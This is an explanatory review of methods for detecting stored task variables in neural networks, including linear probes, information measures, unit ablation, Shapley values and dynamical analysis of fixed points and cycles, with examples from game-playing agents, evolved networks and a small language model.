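A Sokoban player can see the full state of the game, so the counting argument does not show that an agent needs memory to play it. An agent with enough computation per step could work out each move from scratch. This agent still learned to hold a readable plan, probably because it could improve the plan over several steps.

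### Hidden states and reward

Allchin studied tasks with a hidden state. In the simplest, a string of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent earns a reward if the number of 1s is even at the end. The agent sees every symbol but has to keep track of the hidden state, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Because the rules are known exactly, Allchin could calculate the best achievable reward and compare it with the agent's. Allchin also used a probe to test whether the hidden state could be read from the agent's network.

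Across 153 randomly generated tasks of this general kind, the probe failed to recover the state in 106 (a corrected score below 0.5). Agents on those tasks mostly played badly, earning a median of 48 per cent of the best achievable reward. They reached 85 per cent in only two of the 106. Nonlinear probes changed the result in just three cases. High reward without a readable state was therefore possible but rare. This does not conflict with the counting argument, because an agent can confuse some states and still earn 85 per cent of the best reward.

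An agent could play poorly even when a probe could read the state from its network. In a task that rewarded strings ending in 1000, the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, but the agent earned only 41 per cent of the best reward.

A low score is harder to interpret when the hidden variable depends on chance. *SkyNet* (2026) reports an R² of only 0.168 for the total of an opponent's hidden cards and 0.076 for the player's own, and only in a version with extra training targets. No player can work out a card it has no evidence about, so even a perfect memory might not score much higher. It would be better to compare these results with the score of an ideal belief state.

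### Counting failed logins

In a 2026 experiment, the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B processed transcripts of about 4,000 invented sessions on a login system. Three failed attempts lock the account permanently, but logging out resets the count. A session is always in one of six states: logged in; logged out with zero, one or two failures; locked; or in breach of the rules. The transcript never gives the state, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two.

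A linear probe on the model's activity identified the state correctly 88.6 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common state would have scored 20 per cent, and a predictor that used only the words of the transcript scored 76.9 per cent. In a harder test, the same events could lead to different states depending on their order. The probe scored 80.8 per cent on this test, where no method that ignores order can exceed 60.4 per cent. A probe on an untrained copy of the model did much worse. A control with random labels showed that probes on the early layers partly memorised the wording of the transcripts, so the experimenters used layer 18 for later analyses even though layer 4 gave higher accuracy.

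The probe could not reliably identify states that depended on counting to three. It recognised "two failures" only 70 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for states such as "logged in", and when it was wrong it usually chose "locked". When only the order of events distinguished those two states, it was right 50.8 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Stating the rules at the start of the transcript raised this to only 56 per cent.

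Such errors could mean that the model stored a definite but wrong count, or that there was no count to read. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and compared them on the cases the original probe had misclassified. If the model had stored a wrong count, both probes should have detected it, but they agreed only 34 per cent of the time. Still, the errors followed a partial pattern, becoming more common as turns passed without a failed login. The original probe correctly identified "two failures" 82 per cent of the time immediately after a failed login, but only 10 per cent of the time after five to eight uneventful turns, when it mostly output "locked". A probe with no count to read might also drift this way, since a locked account stays locked and long quiet stretches may be more common in locked sessions.

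If the model kept no running count, it may not have needed one. A transformer can look back at earlier parts of a transcript, so it could in principle count the failures when a question required it. A recurrent network with no access to past inputs could not do this. The model in this experiment also only read the sessions and never had to act on them.

### Information beyond the sensors

All these probes depend on a choice about what kind of function to fit. Marstaller and colleagues avoided that choice with R, their measure of what internal states add to the sensor readings. R has nothing to do with R², and it counts any kind of statistical relationship. It is the difference between two uncertainties:

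R = I(E : M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

H(E | S) is the uncertainty about the environment that remains once the sensor readings are known, and H(E | S, M) is what remains once the internal states are known too.

Suppose that a block is equally likely to be small or large, that the sensors reveal its size on half of the steps and give no information about it on the other half, and that an internal unit matches its size 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of step. The unit adds no information when the sensors reveal the size, because no uncertainty remains. On the other steps, it reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. Averaged over all steps, R is about 0.27 bits. Without the condition on S, the unit would score 0.53 bits, half of which the sensors already supply.

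Marstaller and colleagues evolved networks to play their block-catching game. In each run, they tested a population of 100 agents on all 80 possible starting conditions. Better players had more offspring, and mutations altered the networks over 10,000 generations. The researchers did 200 runs with ordinary neural networks, which are built from weighted sums, and 200 with Markov Brains, which consist of logic gates that read and write units that are either on or off.

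R rose over the generations in both types, but it rose more in the Markov Brains, which also played better. 18 of the 200 runs ended with a perfect player, while the best neural network made 77 correct decisions out of 80. Markov Brains with higher R at the end tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. R therefore increased as the neural networks improved, but it did not predict which of them would play best.

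Marstaller and colleagues suspect that memories form less easily in networks of weighted sums. Their measurement method may also be partly responsible for the low R. To calculate R, they reduced each unit's graded output to one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below zero. They argue that this introduces no bias, but their mathematical argument is exact only when the output is divided very finely, and two values is the coarsest possible division. Discarding detail can only lower R, so the neural networks may have carried more information than R measured.

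The internal states matched the past better than the present. R was higher for the environment one step earlier than for the current one, peaked at two steps earlier, and fell at three. An agent needs at least two steps to see which way a block is moving, so we would expect roughly this lag from a memory built from successive observations.

### One unit or all of them

Calculating R separately for each unit and each feature can also show where the information is. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) used this method to compare Markov Brains, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with extra machinery for storing information, on a similar block-catching game. Each type evolved in 400 separate populations, and the comparison used only the agents that played perfectly: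 154 Markov Brains, 130 simple recurrent networks and 64 LSTMs.

The researchers called information "smeared" when one unit carried information about several features or several units carried information about one feature. To score a unit, they compared how much information it carried about the two features in each possible pair, then added up the smaller amounts. A unit with 0.2 bits about the block's direction, 0.3 about its size and 0.5 about its location scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A unit that carries information about only one feature scores 0.

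Simple recurrent networks spread information the most, often over nearly all their units. Markov Brains spread it the least, and particular units began encoding the block's direction early in evolution and continued to do so. LSTMs were in between, and the amount of information in each unit kept changing over the generations. A likely reason is that the two neural networks are fully connected, so one mutation can affect many units, while a change to one of a Markov Brain's logic gates affects only a few.

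All these agents played perfectly, so the game does not determine whether a feature has its own unit. That depends at least partly on how the network is built. The layout may matter in practice, because the network types with more smearing did worse when the researchers added noise to the sensors. But this comparison does not establish that smearing was the cause, because the three types differ in many other ways. The networks were also evolved, and ones trained by the usual gradient methods might arrange their information differently. A unit-by-unit score also misses any feature that two units reveal only together.

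### Readable but unused

Neither a probe nor R distinguishes information that a network uses from what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what is readable and what is used in a vision model that counts objects. In the final layer, the count was readable from the parts corresponding to the objects, but those parts had no influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the corresponding parts influenced the answer even though the count was barely readable from them.

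Sometimes the network does use a variable and the probe finds it in the wrong place. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this can happen. Consider the separate directions in which a network's activity varies, chosen so that they are uncorrelated with one another. The weight that a probe gives to each direction is

w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the variable, v is how much the activity varies along it, λ is the ridge penalty and n is the number of samples. Suppose that a direction the network uses has c = 2 and v = 4, while one it ignores has c = 0.001 and v = 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the ignored direction dominates the probe. If λ/n is 0.1, they become about 0.49 and 0.01.

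Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that predicts the output of a process with three hidden states, for which the correct belief state is known exactly. An ordinary least-squares probe read out the belief state almost perfectly, with about a fortieth of the error of the ridge probe that steered the network best. But editing the activity along the least-squares probe's directions barely changed the transformer's predictions. Edits along the ridge probe's directions changed them mostly as they should, so the transformer was using its belief state, but not along the directions that gave the most accurate readout. Testing on held-out data did not expose the problem, because the least-squares probe was still about ten times more accurate there.

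Copies of the same network can differ in how much they rely on a state that a probe can read. Allchin's agents, from five training runs, did a task that rewarded strings ending in 101. The hidden state was readable from their activity. When Allchin edited the activity to represent a different state, the agents switched to the action appropriate to that state in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random edits. Two of the five agents responded no more to these edits than to random ones. Such edits, and ablation of the units that carry a variable, are the way to find out whether a network relies on what a probe can read.

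### One probe for several contexts

A probe's score can also hide a change in how a network encodes a variable. The network described earlier keeps the ball's height in unit 7 when the rule is to meet the ball and in unit 12 when the rule is to dodge it. If heights are measured from the middle of the frame and the idle unit outputs zero, a probe fitted to all the trials can add the two outputs and get an R² of 1 under both rules, even though the network uses different units. A probe fitted only to the "meet" trials would rely on unit 7 alone, predict zero on every "dodge" trial, and get an R² of about 0 there.

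Pooling can also hide a variable. If a single unit outputs the height under one rule and minus the height under the other, a linear probe fitted to equal numbers of both kinds of trial scores 0, although a separate probe for each rule would score 1. This probably explains why linear probes for "black" did poorly on Othello-GPT. The players alternate, so a black piece is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and a code for "mine" reverses its relationship to "black" at every turn.

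The same thing can happen between phases of a single trial. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* examined an agent that played a version of the block game perfectly. It had to catch the smallest blocks and any medium-sized ones moving right, and avoid the rest. Over the whole fall, it used all four of its sensors and two memory units. In the last quarter of the fall, the sensors had no influence, and one memory unit drove the movement. That unit held the direction of movement, and the network no longer carried the block's size. By then the agent had positioned itself correctly relative to the block, so it no longer needed the size.

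## What happens when units are removed or disturbed

If a network performs worse after a researcher ablates some of its units, those units affected its behaviour. It is harder to establish whether they stored a task variable, partly because the result of the ablation depends on what the researcher substitutes for their normal outputs.

### Choosing a replacement

Researchers often replace a unit's output with zero. Hintze and Adami (2023) argue in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* that this comes closest to cutting the unit out of the network, because a unit that outputs zero adds nothing to the sums that later units compute. Other researchers replace the output with its average or a random number.

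These choices can give different answers. Suppose a network with two units, s and c, moves a paddle right if s + c − 1 is positive and left if it is negative. Unit s stores the side where the ball will land, as 1 for right and −1 for left, and both sides are equally common. Unit c stores nothing and always outputs 1, which cancels the −1, so the intact network always picks the correct side.

| Replacement | Effect of replacing s | Effect of replacing c |
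|---|---|---|
| Zero | Paddle never moves | Paddle never moves right |
| The unit's average | Paddle never moves | None |
| Random number from −1 to 1 | Paddle moves in a random direction | Half of the moves to the right fail |

Replacing c with zeros or noise makes it look like part of the memory. Only replacing it with its average correctly shows that it isn't. Other fixed values are no more reliable. Hintze and Adami point out that forcing such a unit to 1 would have no effect, while forcing it to −1 could have a large effect.

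Replacing a unit's output with its average can mislead too. In normal play s is always 1 or −1, so setting it to 0 puts the network in a state that never otherwise occurs. Another unit might output 1 − s², which is 0 in normal play but 1 when s is set to 0. If that unit has a strong connection to the paddle, the ablation will cause a movement unrelated to the lost memory. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activity outside its natural range. This can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how the network responds to these states.

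A researcher can test a whole memory by freezing it, which means holding every memory unit at a constant value for the entire episode. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, recommend using each unit's average as the constant. The network may have learned to rely on the memory as a constant offset, like c in the example, and setting the units to zero would remove that offset along with the information.

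### Early tests on games, carts and robots

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used a much gentler disturbance. Its agents played Atari games using an LSTM with 256 units. At each step, the researchers shrank the LSTM's memory by 1 per cent and measured how much the network's scores for the possible actions changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball met the paddle. In Space Invaders, there was no clear pattern.

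A 1 per cent change is unlikely to take the network far from its normal states. But it shrinks everything in the memory, so we cannot tell from it which variable mattered. Greydanus and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent might be most sensitive at that moment to any disturbance, whether or not it involves memory. Disturbing the visual signal by the same proportion at the same steps would help check this.

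The measure also detects only effects on the agent's next action. If an agent stores the ball's velocity now and uses it ten frames later, disturbing its memory now may not change the next action. The result therefore suggests when the agents used their memory, but they could have stored the information much earlier.

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) removed far more units, from agents without recurrent memory. One agent had to swing a pendulum up and hold it there, another did the same with a pole on a moving cart, and a third balanced a pole that was already upright on a cart. Each network had a layer of 400 units followed by one of 300. The researchers set between 5 and 90 per cent of the units in one layer to zero for a whole episode.

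The balancing agent could generally lose half of its first layer without any effect, and the pendulum agent could lose a third of its second layer with little effect. But removing even a small part of the second layer sharply reduced the reward for both agents with carts. The agent that had to swing up a pole on a cart also failed after losing one particular block of 20 units from its first layer, although it coped with losing most other blocks of that size.

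Meyes and colleagues suggest that the harmless ablations removed spare units or ones whose information other units also held. Some ablations even raised the reward, perhaps because the missing units had been competing with others. They also infer that the first layer handles swinging up and the second handles the cart. This inference is less convincing, because they compared only one agent per task, and separately trained networks may divide these functions differently.

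An ablation can affect one phase of a task more than another. In one failure, the agent swung the pole up, held it briefly, dropped it and tried again. The units were silenced throughout, but the obvious failure came during balancing. But the network's activity had differed slightly from normal since the start, so the agent may have begun balancing from a worse position. An experimenter could test this by silencing the units only after a normal swing-up.

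Dai and colleagues did test memory. They trained agents to reach a target with one of two simulated robot arms, Fetch or Jaco, using a camera image. Some agents also received readings from the arm's joints. Half of the agents trained in a plain scene, and the others in scenes whose colours and textures changed at every step. The researchers then tested all the agents in the plain scene, with the LSTM either working normally or frozen at its average. The table gives the percentage of targets reached.

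| Robot | Joint readings | Plain training, normal memory | Plain training, frozen memory | Varied training, normal memory | Varied training, frozen memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | 100 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 65.8 |
| Fetch | Yes | 100 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 83.8 |
| Jaco | No | 99.5 | 91.9 | 65.0 | 42.2 |
| Jaco | Yes | 99.5 | 94.3 | 99.1 | 74.6 |

Freezing the memory hardly affected the agents trained in the plain scene, but it lowered the performance of those trained in varied scenes by 16 to 33 percentage points. The target stays still and is usually visible, so a single image is almost enough for the task. When colours keep changing, any one image is less reliable, and the agents may have learned to combine several. These agents still depended on memory in the plain scene, where other agents did almost as well without it. A drop in performance after ablation therefore shows that a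 particular network relies on its memory, but not that the task requires memory.

The memory these agents relied on needed little training. When Dai and colleagues reset the recurrent layer's connections to their original random values, nearly all the agents still performed well. Random connections preserve traces of past inputs, and the trained parts of the network may have used those traces.

### Why one unit at a time is not enough

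In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) silenced every unit and cut every connection of a small network that played Space Invaders. The network played poorly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a human. It had six output units, one for each possible action, and the agent took the action whose unit was most active.

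Silencing the output unit for "no action", along with its 11 connections, did no harm. But cutting just one of those connections, the unit's connection to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection. This loop normally suppressed the unit. Without it, a signal from one input kept the unit highly active, so the agent chose "no action" too often. Cutting the connection from that input as well restored normal play.

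Neuroscientists call this kind of recovery after a second injury the Sprague effect, which was first described in cats. It shows why impaired performance after a single ablation is hard to interpret. The loop prevented another signal from taking over, and the agent no longer needed the loop once that signal was gone. The loop therefore did not hold information that the agent needed to play.

Redundancy causes the opposite error, making units that matter appear useless. Suppose two units hold copies of the same variable, and the network scores 100 points with either copy but 0 if both are removed. Removing one unit at a time has no effect on the score. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is fairer. It is the average increase in score when a given unit is added to the network, taken over every possible order of adding the units. The first copy added raises the score by 100 points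 and the second adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 50.

Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. The "no action" unit ranked as the most influential, although removing it alone had done no harm.

A unit's activity is also a poor guide to its importance. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, calculated Shapley values at each moment for the units of a recurrent network that predicted a chaotic signal. One unit's output barely fluctuated, but the unit contributed substantially to the prediction because later processing amplified its effect. If recruitment means being active and having an effect, experimenters have to measure the effect separately.

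### Finding the units that relay a variable

Even 20 units form more than a million possible groups, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Hintze and Adami developed a way to choose which groups to remove. They calculate how much information a group passes from the input to the network's answer:

I_R = H(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y_0)

X_in is the feature that the network should report, X_out is its answer, Y_R is the group of units under study, and Y_0 is the rest of the layer. The expression measures the information shared by the input, the answer and the group but absent from the rest of the layer. R, the measure Marstaller and colleagues used for block-catching agents, counts information about the world whether or not it reaches the answer.

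All the information passes through the layer, so the formula is equivalent to a subtraction:

I_R = I(X_in; X_out) − I(X_in; X_out; Y_0)

The first term is all the information that gets from the input to the answer, and the second is the part that the remaining units also hold. Consider a network that perfectly remembers whether a block was large or small, which is one bit. If two units each hold a copy, either one alone relays 1 − 1 = 0 bits, but the pair relays one bit. If the units instead match for large blocks and differ for small ones, neither holds any information by itself, so each relays 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Both results match the effect of ablation, since removing one of two copies is harmless but removing either of two units that must be compared destroys the memory.

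Hintze and Adami rank the units with a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead. It starts with all the units in Y_R and tries moving each one to Y_0. It then makes the move that leaves the most relayed information in Y_R, and repeats this until one unit remains. For 12 units, this takes at most 78 calculations, while testing every possible group would take 4,095. If two units hold identical copies of the information, moving either one first leaves the same amount in Y_R, so their order in the ranking is arbitrary.

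Hintze and Adami tested the method on networks that recognised handwritten digits with 20 hidden units. They trained one network in the usual way and assembled another from ten pairs of units, each pair trained to recognise a single digit. In the assembled network, relayed information explained at least 75 per cent of the variation in damage across ablations. In the ordinary network, where many units shared the information, it explained at least 45 per cent.

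### Memories that stay and memories that move

Hintze and colleagues then applied the method to recurrent networks. In their memory task, a network receives three signals and later has to report whether each was above or below an average value. In their block task, a block moves past a simple camera, and the network later reports the block's size, brightness and direction of movement. The block task is harder because the network must combine information from several sensors and points in time.

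After the last informative input, the network receives blank inputs during a delay before it has to answer. The researchers used five fixed delays, from one to five steps, and a sixth condition in which the delay varied randomly over the same range. They compared plain recurrent networks with LSTMs and GRUs, which are a simpler relative of the LSTM. Every network had 12 recurrent units feeding three outputs. They used 20 networks for each combination of task, delay and type, 720 in all, and replaced any that failed to reach 98 per cent accuracy within 2,000 rounds of training.

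They ranked the units separately for each of the three features, using the activity just after the last informative input. They then set units to zero at that same point, first all 12 and then smaller groups of the highest-ranked ones. Removing all the units destroyed the memory. Removing a smaller group chosen for one feature, such as the block's size, reduced accuracy on that feature more than on the other two. Removing units that were not among the highest-ranked for a feature had little effect.

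The losses extended across features because units often carried more than one. Hintze and colleagues give the example of a unit with four possible outputs: −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1. The sign could indicate whether the block is bright or dark, and the distance from zero could indicate whether it is large or small. Setting such a unit to zero would remove both features at once.

Repeating the information measurement at every step of the memory task showed that in LSTMs and GRUs, the information settled into certain units within about three steps and then stayed there. In plain recurrent networks trained on a fixed delay, it moved from unit to unit at each step. Plain networks trained on random delays kept it in place, much as LSTMs and GRUs did.

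We would expect this if the networks learned only as much stability as their training required, since a steady code is convenient mainly when the delay is unpredictable. Hintze and colleagues note that plain recurrent networks can be extremely sensitive to timing. A network trained to answer at the eleventh step may do so perfectly but fail if it must wait one more step.

Hintze and colleagues describe the movement as a drift and suggest that it reflects the difficulty plain networks have in preserving information over long sequences. That may be true for longer delays, but these networks kept the information as it moved, since they were at least 98 per cent accurate at the delay they had trained on.

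However, the ablations do not directly test memories that move between units. The researchers silenced units at only one point, just after the last informative input, and their detailed results for the memory task come from networks trained on random delays, in which the information stays in the same units. A stronger test would silence the same unit at different steps of a fixed delay. If the information passes through that unit only at the second step, silencing it then should impair the answer much more than silencing it at the fourth. In a network with a steady code, silencing the unit at any step of the delay should impair the answer.

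### Rule units that behaviour did not depend on

Ablation sometimes confirms the role that a unit's activity suggests. AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger (2021), in *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL*, trained an LSTM that could store its internal state at the end of an episode and retrieve it later. On each trial, the agent first turned towards a central cross and then chose between two objects. The same object earned the reward throughout an episode, and the same pair could return in a later episode. When a pair returned, a learned gate controlled how much of each unit's stored value the agent restored.

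The gates were almost fully open for about a quarter of the units and almost closed for about 30 per cent. The researchers called units with more open gates "episodic" and those with more closed gates "abstract". Setting abstract units to zero made the agent take longer to reach the cross, which it had to do regardless of which objects were present. Removing the quarter of units with the most open gates hardly affected the time to reach the cross but reduced performance on the first choice between familiar objects by 30 per cent. These units therefore seem to have stored which object had earned the reward before.

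AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2022) later got a very different result in *Epiphenomenal representations of abstract rules in a connectionist model*. They trained an agent that combined a recurrent network with an associative memory, which retrieves a past pattern when given a related one, on a task that neuroscientists had developed for monkeys. The subject sees one picture and, after a delay, another. The rule in force is the context, and it determines whether the subject should respond when the pictures match or when they differ.

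After training, some units in the recurrent network responded selectively to the rule, much like neurons found in monkeys' brains. When AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated these units, performance hardly changed, though ablating other units in the same network could severely damage it. From the activity alone, someone would probably have concluded that the agent used the rule-selective units to follow the rule.

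AlKhamissi and colleagues call such representations epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the behaviour without causing it. The agent's important units were different ones in the same region, so damage to the whole region would have impaired rule-following even though the encoding did not cause it. The same could be true of a brain, yet researchers commonly conclude that neurons encoding a rule cause rule-following when damage to their region impairs it. Fakhar and colleagues cite a study of macaques that also found decodable information about a task in brain regions that were not causally relevant to it.

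If the cue for the rule has disappeared by the time the second picture arrives, the agent can follow the rule only if something inside it differs between the two rules, by the counting argument. But this difference may be in units that look much less like rule units, or in the associative memory. The rule units might also hold a spare copy of the information, in which case removing them alone would do little harm even if the agent normally used them. To distinguish an unused representation from a redundant one, an experimenter could silence the rule units together with other groups and see whether this does more damage than silencing the other groups alone.

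The ablations also cover only behaviour after training. The rule units could have helped the agent learn the task and become unnecessary later. Testing this would require silencing them during training.

The contrast with the study by Hintze and colleagues comes partly from how the researchers chose units. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units whose activity indicated the rule. Hintze and colleagues looked for information that the units shared with both the input and the final answer, which is more likely to find the units that matter. But sharing information with the answer is still only a correlation, so they also needed the ablations.

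### Working backwards from success

Most ablation experiments remove some units and measure how well the network then performs. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) instead ask which units were likely to have been available, given that the network succeeded.

They describe each ablation by a mask, a list with a 1 for every unit left alone and a 0 for every unit set to zero. Before any testing, all masks count as equally likely. The researchers then weight each mask m by how well the network performs task t with it:

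P(m | t, correct) ∝ p / (1 − p)

Here p is the network's accuracy with that mask. They use the odds, p / (1 − p), because plain accuracy differs too little between good and bad masks. An accuracy of 95 per cent gives odds of 19, while 50 per cent gives odds of 1.

If a unit is necessary, nearly all the probability goes to masks that keep it. If it interferes with the task, most of the probability goes to masks that remove it. A unit that makes no difference is kept about half the time.

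The method can also detect redundancy. Suppose two units hold copies of a variable, and accuracy is 95 per cent with at least one copy but 5 per cent with neither. Removing either unit alone would then have no effect. The three masks that keep a copy each have odds of 19, and the fourth has odds of about 0.05. Each unit is therefore present with a probability of about 67 per cent overall, but 99.7 per cent among the masks that remove the other.

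Nam and colleagues applied the method to a network that answers questions about 350 animals. The network receives an animal and one of 36 kinds of feature, such as category, behaviour or what the animal is made of, and must produce that animal's features of that kind. Given "elephant" and "category", for example, it should answer that an elephant is an animal. A layer of 24 units encodes the kind of feature, which is the context. The researchers trained ten copies of the network and ablated only this layer.

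Many units were highly active during a task but mattered little for it. Knowing whether a successful mask kept a particular unit reduced uncertainty about which task the network was performing by only about 4 per cent on average, whereas knowing the whole mask reduced it by about 83 per cent. The same units therefore contributed to many tasks, in different combinations.

These combinations seem to be fairly simple. If the information from the 24 units did not overlap, their contributions of about 4 per cent each would add up to roughly 100 per cent, more than the 83 per cent for the whole mask. So many small, partly overlapping contributions can produce these figures, without units whose effects make sense only in combination. As further evidence, Nam and colleagues found that within a single task, dependencies between units accounted for less than 5 per cent of the uncertainty about which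 units a successful mask would keep.

The network has no recurrent connections and receives the context with every question, so it never has to remember which task it is doing. The researchers also knew where to look, because the network was designed with a separate layer for the task. Applying the method to a stored variable would require masks for different moments as well as different units. The 24 units already allow almost 17 million masks, and choosing a mask independently at each of two steps would raise the number to about 280 trillion. Nam and colleagues expect larger networks to require approximations, such as testing a sample of the masks.

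## How a variable is kept during a delay

Even a complete list of the units that matter at each moment would not explain how a value gets from one moment to the next. Dynamical analysis tackles this by treating a recurrent network as a rule that turns the present state and input into the next state:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t))

Here h is the list of all the units' outputs and u is the input. During a delay the input is usually constant, so the rule alone determines how the activity changes.

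### Fixed points and stability

Consider a network with a single unit that feeds back into itself with a weight of 2:

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With no input, the unit has three fixed points, −0.96, 0 and 0.96, which are outputs that reproduce themselves. If the unit starts at 0.1, its output goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles at 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it settles at −0.96.

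To test whether a fixed point x* is stable, we linearise the rule there, replacing the curve with its slope. One step turns a small disturbance d into about 2(1 − x*²)d. At 0 the slope is 2, so the disturbance doubles. At 0.96 and −0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so the disturbance shrinks and both points are attractors.

This unit can store one bit, such as the side on which a ball will land. Only a strong input changes the stored bit, so weak noise does not erase it. A brief input of 1 moves the unit from −0.96 to −0.72, and it then returns to −0.96. A brief input of 3 moves it to 0.80, past the boundary at zero, and it settles at 0.96.

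With many units, the slope becomes a table called the Jacobian, which lists how much each unit's next output changes when each unit's present output changes slightly. Along certain directions, a step only multiplies a disturbance by a number, the eigenvalue. The disturbance dies out if the eigenvalue's size is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If the size is very close to 1, the disturbance stays roughly as it is, so the network can hold a graded value along that direction. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the activity rotates. The code that turned by 15 degrees per step, for example, has a pair of size exactly 1. (For networks described in continuous time, stability requires eigenvalues with negative real parts instead.)

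In large networks, researchers search for fixed points numerically. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, took 1,000 states from a network's normal behaviour and adjusted each one to reduce its distance from the state that would follow. They kept the points where the activity moved orders of magnitude more slowly than normal. Such searches often include "slow points", where the activity still drifts a little, because a memory that has to last one second doesn't need a perfect fixed point.

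### Steady activity

*Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) describes the textbook case. A network receives a cue of +1 or −1 and, after a delay, a second cue, then outputs whether the two match. The first cue sends the activity to one of two fixed points, where it stays during the delay. The second cue then moves the activity to one of four other fixed points, one for each combination of cues. The first two fixed points must be stable enough to hold the activity through the delay while still letting the second cue move it away.

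A probe fitted any time after the activity settles will work for the rest of the delay. Both the output and the code persist within the trial.

Graded values are harder to hold because they need a continuous line or ring of fixed points. Suppose a unit without the tanh function multiplies its output by w at each step. If w is exactly 1, it holds any value forever. If w is 0.99, a stored height of 5 shrinks to 1.8 after 100 steps, and if w is 1.01, it grows to 13.5. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, call this the fine-tuning problem. Almost any small change to the connections destroys a continuous attractor. The one-bit memory avoids this problem because its two attractors survive small changes in the weight. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports that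 GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn a task that required holding a location through a delay without input. The paper attributes this to a bias towards discrete attractors.

Stable attractors also make learning difficult. Gradient training depends on how a small change early in a trial affects the error at the end. In the one-unit network, each step at an attractor shrinks that effect to a sixth, so after ten steps less than one part in 50 million remains. Park and colleagues point out that such a network can therefore store one bit indefinitely yet lack a usable signal for learning over long delays.

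### Sequences and cycles

In a sequence, different units are active at different times during the delay. A probe fitted halfway through gives most weight to the units active then. Later those units are nearly silent, so the probe's prediction hardly depends on the stored value, although a new probe fitted at the later time would recover it.

Orhan and Ma (2019), in *A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations underlying short-term memory*, trained recurrent networks on several memory tasks while varying both the tasks and the networks. The networks' activity ranged from sequential to nearly steady. Tasks with more complicated timing favoured sequences, as did stronger initial coupling between units. Delays of unpredictable length favoured steady activity, as Hintze and colleagues later found in plain recurrent networks.

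A sequence also tracks elapsed time, which some tasks require. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a network had to wait a fixed time before responding. Perfectly steady activity cannot solve this task, because the output has to change without new input. The researchers limited the connections in some networks of 100 units so that two numbers could describe each network's dynamics, and mapped how those numbers changed.

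The trained networks produced sequences in two ways. In some, activity moved slowly past a line of slow points, states where activity changes very little, and became steady after the trial. Others entered a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby activity, and kept repeating the sequence after the trial. The two mechanisms looked equivalent during the trial. High learning rates tended to produce limit cycles and low ones slow points, and one network switched from slow points to a limit cycle during training. In a simplified mathematical model, the highest learning rate at which slow points can form falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay divides that rate by 16 to 32.

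When Kurtkaya and colleagues added 30 milliseconds after the response period, most networks learned limit cycles, whereas without it they typically ended at stable points. Performance was similar. A cycle found in an animal's brain could therefore be an effect of how the experiment ended each trial. However, these networks always started from the same state, so they only had to remember when to respond. The researchers also trained more than 35,000 networks, mostly on tasks where the network had to remember which of two cues it had received.

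Activity that repeats in a cycle can store a value as well as time. If a disturbance pushes the activity off the loop, the activity returns to it, but a push along the loop permanently changes the phase. A probe fitted at one moment soon fails, like the fixed readout of the rotating code, but works again when the activity completes a full cycle.

Two oscillations with the same frequency can store a value in their phase difference. Suppose one pair of units outputs cos(ωt + φ) and sin(ωt + φ), and another outputs cos(ωt) and sin(ωt). Multiplying the matching outputs and adding the products gives cos φ at every step, even though all four units keep changing. A linear probe cannot recover this value because doing so requires multiplying outputs. Park and colleagues argue that cycles and quasi-periodic attractors, which combine oscillations and never exactly repeat, preserve learning signals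 over long delays without the fine-tuning that a line of fixed points requires.

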